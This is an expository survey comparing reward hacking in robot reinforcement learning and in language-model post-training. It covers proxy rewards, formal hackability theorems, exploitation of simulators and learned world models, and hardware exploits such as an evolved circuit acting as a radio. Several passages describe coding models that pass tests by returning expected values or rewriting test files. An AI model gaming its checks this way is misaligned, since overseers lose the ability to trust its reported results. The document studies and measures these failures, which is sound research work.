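# Reward hacking in robot control and in language model training: a comparison

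## Rewards, proxies and the two training pipelines

Reward hacking is behavior that scores well on a training reward without doing what the designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts toward the behavior that scored higher. Roboticists use this method to teach machines to walk, fly and handle objects. Language model developers first pretrain a network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning in post-training to teach it to answer questions or repair software. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their builders and concluded that large-scale pretraining has not removed the failures familiar from older reinforcement learning, and sometimes makes them worse.

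When a robot learns to walk or a language model learns to fix bugs, the policy is the trained system that chooses the actions. The robot's actions are motor commands, and the language model's are tokens (words or pieces of words) and tool calls. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as twenty seconds of movement from a standing start, or everything the model writes and runs between reading a bug report and submitting a patch. The reward is the number that training assigns to what happened.

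Designers cannot directly measure whether a robot "walks well" or a coding model "fixed the bug", so they reward something they can measure. They reward the robot for distance covered and the coding model for passing tests. These scores are proxy rewards, which stand in for the true objective, what the designers want. Where possible, designers assess the true objective with something the policy did not train on, such as a motion-capture check that the robot stays on its feet or a second set of tests withheld from the model.

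Both proxies leave room for an exploit, which is one particular way of earning the reward without achieving the intended outcome. A coding model can pass a test by returning the exact value that the test expects and computing nothing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. ("Specification gaming" is their name for reward hacking.)

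An unexpected solution is not always an exploit, though. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a simulated robot arm for getting a can next to a pot. Every demonstration in the training data showed the arm grasping the can, moving it and setting it down. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed the can across the table instead. This is a better solution if only the can's final position matters, but an exploit if the designers also needed the can to stay off the table while it was being moved. The reward is the same in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

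### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same quantity under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies in some environment, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

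$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$.

One function ranks the pair one way and the other ranks it the opposite way. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable.

Suppose the robot covers 8 metres per rollout under the walking policy, all on its feet, and 10 metres under the sliding policy, none on its feet.

| | Proxy reward: metres covered | True objective: metres walked |
|---|---|---|
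| Walking policy | 8 | 8 |
| Sliding policy | 10 | 0 |

The proxy prefers sliding and the true objective prefers walking, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

A designer can sometimes avoid this with a simpler proxy, if there are few possible policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. It gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner values the first option at 1 point and the second at 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks one combination above another that the owner values more.

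That safety depends on the robot making all-or-nothing choices, and it is lost if the robot can sometimes act at random. For example, suppose policy A always cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 2. Policy B cleans the attic and the bedroom on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth, for a proxy reward of 1.8 and a true value of 1.8. B earns more proxy reward, although the owner prefers A.

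The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. On any set of policies that contains an open region of policy space (roughly, some policy together with every slight variation of it), two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. A policy in an open region can always take one action slightly more often and another slightly less. If the exchange rate between the two actions is different under the proxy than under the true reward, some small trade raises one reward and lowers the other.

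Restricting attention to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that rarely act at random, does not allow a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, because both sets still contain open regions. For finite sets of policies, however, such a proxy always exists, as long as the policies do not all behave alike.

The theorem covers finite environments, and it concerns only whether a bad pair of policies exists, not whether training would ever move from the good one to the bad one. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle score badly on dishes and very well on human welfare by solving climate change, though nobody expects training to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. But the result does rule out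 a narrow reward that is safe under unlimited optimization. Skalse and colleagues conclude that protection has to come from limiting the available policies, limiting the optimization, or using methods that do not optimize a reward.

### The robot pipeline

Robot training commonly starts in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move. Engineers write a reward function that reads the simulator's state. The policy issues commands, the simulator computes the results, the reward function scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Recent advances in legged locomotion and drone racing rely on this parallelism.

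Engineers then transfer the policy to a physical robot, where joints flex, friction varies, and battery voltage sags under load. The resulting difference between the policy's performance in simulation and on the robot is called the reality gap. (Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap, and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments.) Part of it comes from model exploitation, where a policy does well in simulation by relying on the simulator's errors. A common precaution is domain randomization, in which engineers vary simulator properties such as friction, masses and lighting during training so that the policy cannot depend on one setting.

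Engineers can also train on the robot itself, but scoring is harder there. The exact position of a cup is available in a simulator, but a physical robot has to estimate it from cameras. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 robot verifiers, meaning anything that scores a rollout. It confines simple true-or-false goal checks to simulation because of this difference. On hardware, a person or a learned model usually has to provide the score.

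Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, use both. Their robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and the policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, meaning one built on a pretrained vision-language model that turns images and instructions into motor commands. Training on a task goes roughly as follows:

1. People demonstrate the task by remote control, and the policy learns to imitate them.
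2. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator who takes over when it goes wrong.
3. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure. The label fixes the reward: −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success, and a large negative number at the end of a failure.
4. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success.
5. Actions that improve on this prediction by enough get the text tag "Advantage: positive", and the rest get a negative tag. The policy trains on all of them with the tags attached, and the engineers then run it with the positive tag switched on.

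Steps 2 to 5 can repeat. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour. The operators' corrections always receive the positive tag, which Amin and colleagues justify by assuming that experts make good corrections.

Since about 2025, many groups have applied reinforcement learning to VLA policies. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, lists recent work that does so in simulation, on physical robots and inside learned world models (neural networks that predict what happens next and can serve as simulators). Li and colleagues' version is among the simplest. After supervised training on demonstrations, the policy makes eight attempts from the same starting point in simulation, and the simulator scores each one 1 for success or 0 for failure. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's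 average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

The check is the only source of information in this procedure, so a failed rollout that the verifier scores as a success (a false positive) receives the same +1.73 as a real success.

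Li and colleagues also tested their policies on two physical arms without any training on real-robot data. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over, but success rates were much lower than in simulation. Average success over four tasks on the physical arms rose from 17.5% before reinforcement learning to 38.5% after it, compared with a rise from 38.3% to 68.8% on a wider set of twelve simulated tasks from the same benchmark.

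### The language model pipeline

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, mostly from the internet, and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers in place of a person. In the standard form, it gives each answer a score $r$, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73%.

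The policy then trains against the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average score from the reward model minus $\beta$ times the policy's distance from its starting point. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting behavior, and $\beta$ sets its strength. In a common variant, another AI model replaces the people who compare answers.

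For mathematics and code, developers can replace the learned score with a program that compares the final answer with the known one, or runs unit tests on the code, and returns a reward, typically 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It seems much safer because confident prose doesn't affect the result. Wang and colleagues object that such checks are narrow. They test only the final answer, not how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a sound proof.

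### Five parts that a policy can exploit

Between them the two pipelines contain five parts whose errors can turn into reward.

| Part | Robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Physics engine or learned world model | None in the basic pipeline |
| Hardware | Motors, joints, cameras and other sensors | No body |
| Programmed check | Goal conditions and hand-written rewards, mostly in simulation | Unit tests, answer checkers |
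| Reward model | Networks that score video of a rollout | Networks that score text, including AI judges |
| Human judge | Success labels, comparisons, corrections | Comparisons between answers |

Only robot training uses hardware or a simulator. Both pipelines use three kinds of verifier (a human judge, a learned model and a programmed check), though seldom all in one training run. Amin and colleagues train robots on hardware, with a human judge and a learned value function that extends the judge's labels to every step. Li and colleagues use a simulator and a programmed check.

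Some cases can fit more than one row. A coding agent works in a real software environment, and if it can edit the test files, the check is part of the environment it acts on. Wang and colleagues put test rewriting in the same class as a robot that exploits a camera angle, because both change the medium through which the overseer sees the result. But fixing test rewriting requires file permissions, while fixing the robot's exploit may require a second camera.

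### What the pipelines now share

Robot policies and language models now share much of their technology, though ten years ago they were quite different. The policy that Li and colleagues trained is built around a 7-billion-parameter language model, LLaMA 2, and their training code extends a library written for language models. They dropped the KL penalty because recent work on language models had done so. *AtomVLA* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by GRPO with a KL constraint to the frozen starting policy, which is the language model recipe with motor commands as the output. *Z-1* (2026) also goes from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO. The main remaining difference is the rollout. A robot has to take a new observation after every few actions, because each action changes the scene, and Li and colleagues found this slower and much more resource-intensive than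 generating text.

This overlap can mislead comparisons between the two settings. Suppose a chatbot trained on a reward model exploits it, while a robot arm trained on a simulator's success check does not exploit that check. The robot's body or its different kind of reward could explain the result. A fair test keeps the body the same and changes the reward.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *CriticHack*, using a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while another drawer stood partly open. Starting from the same policy, they did five training runs with rewards from Robometer, a learned reward model that scores video, and five with rewards from the simulator's own measure of task completion. The robot, task and optimizer were the same in both sets of runs. With the completion signal, success rose by 13.9 percentage points. Wrong-object failures, in which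 the arm opens the other drawer, rose by 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error. With Robometer, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9.

The results also give measured values for the four-number table. Robometer's average score, the proxy, rose by 0.137 for the policies trained on it and by 0.062 for those trained on completion. The completion-trained policies did better on true success, 13.9 against 10.2, although the 95% interval for the difference just reaches zero. The evidence is firmer that the Robometer-trained policies had more wrong-object failures, with a gap of 9.2 points, give or take 3.8. The gap also appeared on a physical arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the completion-trained policies.

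Changing only the reward, with the same robot body, can therefore produce the exploit or remove it. The experiment trained only robot policies, so it does not show how much having a body matters when the reward is the same. Given this result, though, the kind of reward is the first thing to check when a robot and a language model seem to fail differently.

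## Exploits of simulated physics and learned world models

Luo and colleagues' arm opened the wrong drawer because its reward was flawed. A robot can also fail when the reward is exactly what the designers want, if the simulator computes the wrong outcome. Distance covered in ten seconds is a sensible reward for a walking robot, but a simulator that gets friction slightly wrong can reward the robot for movements that would not move it forward on a real floor.

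A policy needs no special ability to find such errors. If a variation of a behavior happens to score higher because of a mistake in the physics, training shifts the policy toward it, as it would for any other improvement, and then tries similar variations. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) contrast this with engineers, who mostly know where their simulation is unreliable and avoid depending on it. An optimization algorithm does not avoid the unreliable parts of a simulation when using them raises the score.

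### Physics engines

Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, and both could move boxes, ramps and sections of wall. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first version of the playing area had no edge, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backward behind it forever. Baker's team enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. For a while the agents then played as the team had hoped, with hiders barricading themselves in with boxes and seekers using ramps to get over the walls.

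Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box can't do this, because there is nothing to push against. The simulated agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and the simulator allowed this whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the area at just the right angle, so that the engine's contact physics let it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

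The reward was correct throughout, since the seekers who surfed on boxes did find the hiders. Only the vanishing ramp was a bug in the ordinary sense. The edge was missing because nobody had written a rule for it, and box surfing came from a simplification in how the agents moved.

A missing rule also explains how a simulated humanoid moved forward without using its feet. In the standard version of this benchmark, a rollout ends as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height. The cutoff saves computing time and makes learning easier, because otherwise good walking is grouped with the thrashing that follows a fall. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the cutoff while searching for as many different gaits as possible, which they sorted by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that share could not be zero for both feet. The robot fell over and slid forward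 on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

This case is less clear-cut than the others. Batra's algorithm rewarded new gaits as well as good ones, so the slide was partly the kind of result it was designed to find. A real humanoid might also manage some version of the slide on a smooth floor. The reward itself never required the humanoid to stay upright. The height cutoff had served as a proxy for that requirement, and a more accurate physics engine would not have added the requirement to the reward.

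### From the simulator to the floor

Mouret and his colleagues measured how such a policy performs outside the simulator. Their robot had four legs and eight motors. Each motor followed a sine wave, and two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the whole gait. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, searched in simulation for the gait that took the robot farthest in ten seconds.

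Over ten runs, the best gait averaged 1.29 m in simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.055 m. On the robot, the same gaits averaged 0.41 m with a standard deviation of 0.43 m, so some held up far better than others. Mouret and colleagues attribute the gap to two familiar weaknesses of simulators. Contact models don't capture slipping well, so any gait that relies on complicated contacts with the ground behaves differently in reality. Small inaccuracies also grow quickly when a robot is often off balance.

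With only two numbers to vary, the team could also map almost every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials on the physical robot, more than fifteen hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation. They filled in the gaps on the physical map by interpolation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the physical one was noisier and seemed to have one. In one corner of the maps, gaits did very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. But many gaits covered more than 0.9 m in both, about as good as hand-tuned gaits, and their movements in simulation also looked like their movements on the robot.

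So the simulator was reliable for some gaits and unreliable for others, and the transferability approach tries to learn which. The algorithm still searches in simulation, but it now aims for both distance covered and a good predicted match between simulator and robot. Every 20 generations, the robot tries the gait that differs most from the rest of the population, and the team records how far the gait's real path departs from its simulated one. A simple interpolation from these few trials estimates the match for every untested gait, based on its simulated distance, average body height and final heading. At the end, the team picks the gait that travels farthest in simulation among those whose predicted match is good enough.

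Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, give the result, which took 11 tests on the physical robot:

| | Distance in simulation | Distance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gait optimized only in simulation | 1.29 m | 0.41 m |
| Gait from the transferability approach | 1.19 m | 1.09 m |

The second gait covered 10 cm less in the simulator but 68 cm more on the floor. It also beat gaits that the team optimized directly on the robot with 20 trials, or optimized in simulation and then adjusted on the robot. It was not the best gait available, since about 1.5 m was possible in both settings.

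Predicting the simulator's errors is often much easier than predicting the robot's performance directly. For example, many simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on body height is enough to flag those gaits. To predict performance from a handful of trials, the algorithm would in effect have to rediscover the physics of a walking robot.

Running a gait on hardware therefore removes the reward for this kind of exploit, because a gait that depends on nonexistent contact forces doesn't take the robot far, and the distance is easy to measure. This works only for gaits that someone runs on the robot, and physical trials are slow enough that the team ran 11 of them and left the rest to simulation. Hardware also protects only against the simulator's errors. A policy can exploit real physics as well, and a flawed reward stays flawed on the robot. The sliding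 robot that Krakovna and colleagues describe would still earn its reward for distance on any real floor where it could slide.

### Learned world models

People wrote the equations in a physics engine and can correct them, but a learned world model's errors are spread across the weights of a neural network, with no equation to correct. These errors tend to be worst in situations that the training data didn't cover.

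In an early example, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to predict what happens next in the video game Doom, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the predicted game. The controller found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from ever shooting. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it fizzle out by moving. A player can't do either in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the predictor's internal state, as if a player could see the game engine's memory, which made it easier to steer the predictor into situations where it was wrong.

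Roboticists now train VLA policies in the same way, using large video generators. The generator takes recent camera images and the policy's motor commands and produces the next few frames. The policy responds to those frames with new commands, and the cycle repeats. A separate network classifies whether the frames show the task completed.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hallucination" for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. In the paper's main illustration, the generated video shows the gripper grasping an object, but the real robot fails to grasp it when given the same commands. The network that judges success correctly identifies the grasp in the video, but the rollout is a false positive, and training reinforces it as strongly as a real success. Testing only the success check, on real footage, would not reveal the problem.

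Hallucinations get worse over a long rollout because the generator builds each new stretch of video on its own earlier frames, so small errors accumulate. They also get worse during training because the policy drifts away from the behavior in the generator's training data. Jiang's team saw this drift in their training curves, where success in the imagined environment kept climbing while success in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that stands in for reality in these experiments, lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the team retrained the world model on 1,000 new rollouts from the improved policy.

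Besides this retraining, WoVR starts some imagined rollouts from recorded images near the moments where the policy tends to fail, so that fewer generated frames precede those moments. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate how badly each stretch of generated video departs from reality, and reduces the reward in proportion. In *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot packs a phone into a box, a task with four stages and about 700 motor commands. Imagined rollouts start equally often from recorded images of the beginning of each stage.

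The table gives success rates before reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning in a world model without the countermeasure, and after the same training with it.

| Countermeasure and test | Before | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: retraining the world model, two LIBERO suites | 50.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues: starts near likely failures, same suites | 50.0% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
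| Chen and colleagues: reduced reward, LIBERO Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Chen and colleagues: reduced reward, LIBERO Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Chen and colleagues: reduced reward, LIBERO Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues: starts at every stage, physical phone packing | 30% | 55% | 75% |

Training in an imperfect world model helped in every row, even without the countermeasure. On these tasks, hallucination reduced the policies' improvement but did not eliminate it. Each WoVR row removes only one countermeasure, so the rows understate the countermeasures' combined effect. WMPO, an earlier method that treats the generator as a plain simulator, provides a cruder comparison. On four LIBERO suites, WMPO raised average success from 40.5% to 50.9%, and WoVR raised it to 69.5%. On a physical Franka arm, the success rates were 51.1% before training, 64.5% with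 WMPO and 80.0% with WoVR. But WMPO also uses a different and smaller video generator, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the countermeasures.

In Chen's experiments, reducing the reward helped on two suites and hurt slightly on the third, where a stronger reduction did better (66.2%). The weaker setting is mild. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, one mostly real and one mostly hallucinated, with hallucination scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The weaker setting reduces their rewards to 0.94 and 0.76. Under the previous section's GRPO arithmetic, the real success gets a weight of about +1.96 and the hallucinated one about +1.48, so training still strongly reinforces the hallucination. At the stronger setting, the weights are about +2.56 and +0.28.

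Chen's team also tested whether the hallucination score agrees with human judgment. People labeled 18 of 50 generated clips as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one faithful clip, the network gave the hallucinated clip the higher score about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did worse than chance, at 31%, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better.

In the phone-packing experiment, the difference between 55% and 75% is only four trials out of 20, but the evidence about the mechanism is more convincing. When the generator simulated the task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages, and objects in the video drifted or disappeared. Starting from recorded images avoided most of this. But when Zhou's team used the same starting images and sampled each stage only as often as ordinary rollouts reached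 it, success fell to 20%, below the starting policy. The policy completed the last stage in 4 of 18 attempts, compared with 15 of 16 when training covered all stages equally. Part of the benefit therefore came from more practice on the last stage, which has little to do with hallucination.

Zhou's simulated experiments give a rough idea of how much the remaining errors lower success rates. On two tasks, policies trained in the WoVR+ world model reached success rates of 91.8% and 93.8% from random starting positions. Policies trained in the actual test environment, with unlimited rollouts, reached 94.5% and 98.8%.

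### When a simulator reverses the order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition, modeled on Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Their definition holds the environment fixed and compares two reward functions. The new one holds the reward fixed and compares two transition models, which are rules for how the world changes after each action. Let $T$ be the real world and $T'$ the simulator, and let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in $T$. The pair is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

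$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi')$ and $J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$.

The quadruped's two gaits satisfy this condition. Let $\pi$ be the gait from the transferability approach and $\pi'$ the one optimized only in simulation. The real robot travels 1.09 m with $\pi$ and 0.41 m with $\pi'$, but the simulated robot travels farther with $\pi'$, 1.29 m compared with 1.19 m. The reward is distance covered in both cases, and only the physics differs.

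The definition concerns how a simulator ranks gaits, not how accurately it measures them. A simulator that overstated every gait's distance by half a meter would be inaccurate but harmless, because the best gait in simulation would still be the best on the real floor. A much more accurate simulator can still rank two gaits in the wrong order if they cover nearly the same distance.

**Exploitation as a kind of hacking.** Every case of model exploitation can be recast as a case of reward hacking. The proof keeps the real world and the original reward, and constructs a second reward function under which the worse policy scores higher. This function rewards each action in each situation according to how much more often $\pi'$ takes it than $\pi$ does. Suppose that over ten seconds on the real floor, $\pi'$ slips for 7 seconds and steps cleanly for 3, while $\pi$ slips for 1 and steps cleanly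 for 9. The constructed reward is then +6 for each second of slipping and −6 for each second of clean stepping, so $\pi'$ scores 42 − 18 = 24 and $\pi$ scores 6 − 54 = −48. The original reward ranks the two gaits the other way, so the two rewards are hackable. The construction always works because the difference between the two policies' scores is a sum of squares (here 36 + 36 = 72). But the second reward is a mathematical device that no designer would write.

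The reverse does not hold. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and one reward function gives a point for each press of the left button while another gives a point for each press of the right. The two rewards rank a policy that always presses left and a policy that always presses right in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But no error in the simulator could reverse either reward's ranking of the policies, because the number of presses is the same whatever the simulator predicts will happen after a press.

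Exploitation is hard to rule out because Skalse and colleagues' main theorem, about sets of policies with an open region, also holds for transition models. It needs a different proof, because a policy's total reward depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way than on the rewards. If some small change to a policy raises the reward in the simulator and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. This can be avoided only if the direction of steepest improvement is the same in both for every policy in the region, in which case simulator and reality must rank all policies identically. As with rewards, considering only near-optimal or almost deterministic policies does not rule out exploitation.

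*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also makes a small correction to Skalse and colleagues' guarantee of a safe proxy for finite sets of policies. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' patterns of behavior do not all lie on a single line. Requiring only that the policies behave differently from each other is not enough. With two policies, any two rewards that each rank one policy above the other give either the same ranking or opposite rankings, so no such proxy can be both safe and different from the true reward.

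Even with this correction, the guarantee does not extend to simulators. The counterexample amounts to a robot that walks on ice and carpet, starts on either with equal probability, and earns a point whenever its gait suits the surface. One policy always uses the right gait, one always uses the wrong gait, and one uses the ice gait everywhere. The first earns a point at every step, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. This holds however the robot moves between the surfaces, so every possible simulator ranks the three policies in the same order.

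No simulator in this example can mislead anyone, but the guarantee still fails because there is no safe simulator with a different ranking. The example therefore shows only that the old guarantee cannot be relied on, not that exploitation is unavoidable when there are few policies. Whether some other condition could replace the guarantee is still an open question.

**The safe horizon.** A designer may not mind small reversals. The paper therefore calls two transition models $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if some pair of policies is reversed with a margin of more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides. Let each step pay between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the simulator's largest error, meaning the most probability that it ever assigns to the wrong next states after a single action. Reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ are impossible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

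$H = \frac{1}{2}\left[(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}\right]$.

The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps that training takes into account. It equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ if each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous one's.

For $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A simulator with a 1% error is safe for 11 steps, and one with a 0.01% error for 101 steps. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 therefore makes the horizon only about nine times longer.

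An example adapted from the proof shows where the limit comes from. A robot walks along a narrow beam, taking short or long steps, and earns 1 point per step until it falls off. In reality, short steps are safe and each long step has a 1% chance of a fall. The simulator swaps these risks, so long steps are safe and each short step has a 1% chance of a fall.

| Effective horizon | Real value: short steps | Real value: long steps | Simulated value: short steps | Simulated value: long steps |
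|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 101 steps | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 101 |

Optimizing in the simulator selects the wrong gait at both horizons. This mistake loses one point over 11 steps, which is exactly the tolerance, and half of the available reward over 101 steps. The simulator's single-step prediction error is 1% in both cases.

This fits what the video models do on long tasks, but the formula is hard to apply to them. For a horizon of 700 steps, about the length of the phone-packing task, it would require an error of no more than two in a million. The theory also assumes a finite number of states and counts every wrong prediction equally. A video model that got the color of the table slightly wrong in every frame would have a $\delta$ close to 1, even though the color doesn't affect the task. And $H$ is a worst-case limit, so many simulators stay safe well beyond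 it. In practice, the formula is useful as a general reason to prefer shorter rollouts. Domain randomization and penalties for uncertain predictions address the same problem in other ways.

Because the definition concerns the order of policies, a natural test of a world model is whether it ranks them correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 imagined and 120 physical rollouts for each combination. The rank correlation between the six imagined success rates and the six real ones was 0.94, which corresponds to swapping one pair of adjacent ranks. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Most of the ranking could also reflect differences in task difficulty, which are easier to predict than which policy is better.

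### What changes when the output is text

The following comparison with language models is an inference from this theory, not a result of the experiments above. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token appended. The training software and the deployed system both compute this exactly, so $\delta$ is zero, the safe horizon has no limit, and even a 10,000-token answer accumulates no simulation error.

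A language model that only writes text therefore has no counterpart to the quadruped's simulated gait, because any sequence of tokens it can write in training can also be written in deployment. This resembles the machine with two buttons, where rewards could be hackable even though no simulator error could matter. Any exploit has to lie in the check that scores the text. The quadruped's exploit stopped working on a real floor, but an answer that exploits a reward model in training can reach a user unchanged.

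This changes once the model uses tools. When a coding agent runs a command, it gets back output it didn't write, from an environment that may differ from the one it will work in later. During training, a fake payment service might accept any card number, or a second language model might play the customer and give in more easily than real customers do. These are simulators in the same sense as a physics engine or a video generator, and a policy can get high reward by relying on their errors.

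Agents can also exploit software that has no realistic physics. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how Samvelyan and colleagues (2019) were training agents to command small armies in the game StarCraft II. The reward went up, and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game then returned control of the units to its built-in AI, a fairly strong player, which fought the battle for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

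How much of this applies to an agent depends on how closely its training tools match the real ones. A Python interpreter can be the same program in training and deployment, in which case it adds no simulation error. A simulated customer is more like a video world model, because both are networks that imitate something their builders can't compute exactly. The simulated customer is likely to be least reliable in conversations unlike those it learned from.

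## Exploits on physical hardware

Training on hardware can reinforce behavior that depends on radio signals, stray electric charge or measuring equipment in the laboratory, which a simulator would include only if its programmers had added them. One well-documented example involves a circuit with no moving parts.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without one. He used a board of programmable switches with ten transistors plugged into it. An evolutionary algorithm chose which switches to close, and a computer scored each circuit on its real electrical output. The target frequency was 25 kHz, or 25,000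 cycles per second.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even when the output was just noise. The score was

$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and $k$ a constant. The part in brackets is largest at exactly 25 kHz, and the fraction rewards steadiness. A signal whose readings were spread evenly between 20 and 25 kHz would get 72% of the full frequency score (0.8 × 22.5/25).

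Circuits with a frequency of 60 Hz or less earned only $a$. Layzell chose this cutoff to exclude one signal from the surroundings, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, which the equipment might have registered as oscillation.

The 20 readings came 100 microseconds apart, so the whole measurement lasted 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to produce a good score. They don't report how many runs ended this way.

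Nobody had supplied the antenna a radio needs, so the circuits used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna. The tracks were connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near and stayed high until the hand moved away or the person touched something grounded.

A longer measurement would probably have lowered these scores, because the fluctuations would have reduced the steadiness fraction. But a circuit that picked up a steady 25 kHz signal from a transmitter would pass a test of any length, and the engineers would have to move or shield the circuit to find out that it was acting as a radio.

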